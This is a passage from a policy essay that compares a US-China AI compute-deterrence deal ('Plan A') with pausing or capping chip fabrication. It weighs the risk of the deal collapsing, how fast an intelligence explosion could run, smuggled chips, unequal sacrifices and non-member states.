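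The main deterrent to breaking the deal is the loss of computing power. Forethought explains that American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and that each country's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running. Each side could also destroy the other's data centres, fabs and robots, which would be placed in special zones for that purpose. Both would keep some chips in "cold storage" outside this arrangement, in proportion to what they owned before the deal.

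*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* cites modelling that puts the chance of the deal dissolving or degrading badly before 2040 at around 50 percent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites a similar figure from the plan, 48 percent within ten years. He adds that its individual authors give the whole scenario only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and objects that a test of a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says that the deal has no decision procedures.

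Forethought makes the strongest argument against letting chips accumulate. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute would make one about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, with 100 times more compute, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, it would take less than a day. Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one. Anyone who suspected a rival of preparing to start one would be tempted to go first.

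Closing fabs would have the opposite effect. If no new chips arrived for five years and a fifth of the remaining stock retired each year, about a third would be left. By the same rule of thumb, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take a little over two. That would still be fast, but governments would have months to react.

Forethought also doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the US broke the deal, China could destroy American computing power only by accepting the loss of its own, and by then the US might have copied its new models elsewhere. The economic damage would be enormous, and a few days of hesitation could be fatal. Fab closures avoid this problem because the capacity is already gone, so nobody has to decide during a crisis to destroy much of the economy.

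The case for monitored production is also strong, because civilian users keep getting chips and AI companies can keep running useful services. Forethought accepts that improving AI with larger models is probably safer than improving it with cleverer software. Large models can write out their reasoning in text that people can read, while more efficient ones might reason in ways nobody can follow. If fabs closed but software research continued, progress would depend on software advances, which are harder to check and easier to leak.

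Hidden chips would also matter less under Plan A. Smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. If all of them still worked and the rest of the world's stock had fallen from 50 million to 16 million after five years without production, they would equal 4 percent of that stock. If the stock had instead grown a hundredfold, they would equal about 0.01 percent. A secret fab would likewise matter more if the rest of the world's stock were shrinking. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a covert project with about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal would have about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040. That estimate applies to Plan A, in which legal projects have far more compute and the world has advanced AI of its own.

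By these estimates, the deal is about five times as likely to collapse as a hidden project is to succeed. That favours limiting the damage from a collapse, and so having fewer chips. But both estimates come from models of an unprecedented event, and closing fabs would change both.

Forethought leans towards pausing hardware first, although it is unsure which approach is safer overall. Its best reason is that a hardware pause is easier to reverse than a build-up of chips. Governments can build more chips if the pause proves too strict, though this takes a while. If chips have multiplied and inspections then fail, governments have to persuade owners to give up very valuable data centres and fabs. The argument is convincing for a ban on new fabs and for an output cap. It is weaker for dismantling the existing industry, because a state might need seven years or more to restore EUV production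 after its suppliers had closed.

Some people discussing Plan A are open to this alternative. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed tightly restricting the supply of chips while algorithms continued to improve, and guessed, without giving a calculation, that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the plan's authors told another commenter that a much longer halt, called Plan S, was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

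### Who would give up what

The US and its partners would lose the most from closing the world's leading-edge fabs, because nearly all of those fabs are on their territory. But a freeze would preserve the American lead in AI chips, so China would give up its chance to catch up. Each government could reasonably say that it was making the larger sacrifice.

Which of them was right would depend on the agreement's scope. Suppose it stopped only EUV production at the end of 2026, when, based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share, the US had 36 million of the world's 50 million H100e and China had 5 million. The American stock would shrink by a fifth each year. If China kept making a million H100e a year with DUV machines, enough to keep its stock at 5 million, the two countries would be level after about nine years. American negotiators would be very unlikely to accept this. If the agreement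 also covered immersion DUV machines, China would lose its only current way of making advanced chips, and the US would keep its lead for as long as the old chips lasted.

Unequal expected shares of control can shorten an agreement even when both sides benefit from it. In Gan's main example, each country expects half of the control at stake in a race. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and cooperation ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. At 60 percent, it ends before month 3. Negotiators might have to compensate the weaker side, for instance with access to AI services or a larger share of any permitted chips.

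Plan A does this by letting China catch up. Forethought reports that in 2040 the US would have 35 percent of the world's compute, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. Published research would also close much of the gap in algorithms. Catching up gives China a good reason to sign, but Forethought worries that it would also put China in a much stronger position to win a race if the deal failed. The US would hold ten times as much compute in cold storage as China, so destroying all other compute would restore the American advantage. China might therefore suspect that the US would not mind the agreement ending that way.

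The power to stop production is also unequal, because China would have no switch equivalent to the one ASML reportedly holds. The Dutch government resists American control of ASML's trade, as its objections to the MATCH Act show, which gives China some assurance that Washington could not simply order the company to restart the machines. But the Netherlands is still an American ally. Plan A's chip controls are fairer in this respect because either country could halt the other's computing.

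The US could also act before China agreed to anything. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. Gan's model partly supports this, since a leader that halts on its own keeps its lead for 12 months but then has to restart or fall behind. Acting alone makes less sense for fabs, because the US could not rebuild them within those 12 months.

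### States that stay outside

An agreement between the US and China would leave many other states free to build AI. MIRI responds that states outside the coalition created by its draft agreement would have to make their own chips, and that coalition members would control nearly all the suppliers those states needed if the right countries joined.

This answer is persuasive for most of the world, since a state with no fabs would need years of visible work to start production. Even China, after spending enormous sums, makes only a tiny fraction of the world's AI computing power by itself, and a poorer state would make less. The answer fails if a state that matters to the supply chain refuses to join. If Taiwan or South Korea stayed out, most advanced production would continue, and if the Netherlands or Germany stayed out, it could sell other outsiders the equipment to expand. Scher and colleagues'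 coalition would therefore need these governments nearly as much as it needs the United States and China.

States outside the agreement would also keep the chips they already owned. A supply ban would shrink that stock over several years, but could not stop a state from using the chips in the meantime.

Plan A offers outsiders more. Astral Codex Ten says that middle powers would receive a share of compute as a condition of joining. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Spreading compute this way would reduce the temptation to stay out but complicate deterrence. Forethought points out that if some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the US and others within reach of China, the US could no longer stop Europe by itself and would have to trust China to help.

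A coalition that closed all its fabs would have no new chips to offer states that joined. It could promise them access to AI services that run on existing chips, but that stock would shrink every year. If the coalition capped output instead, it could supply replacement chips only to members. Keeping a few monitored fabs open might therefore persuade more states to join than closing all of them.
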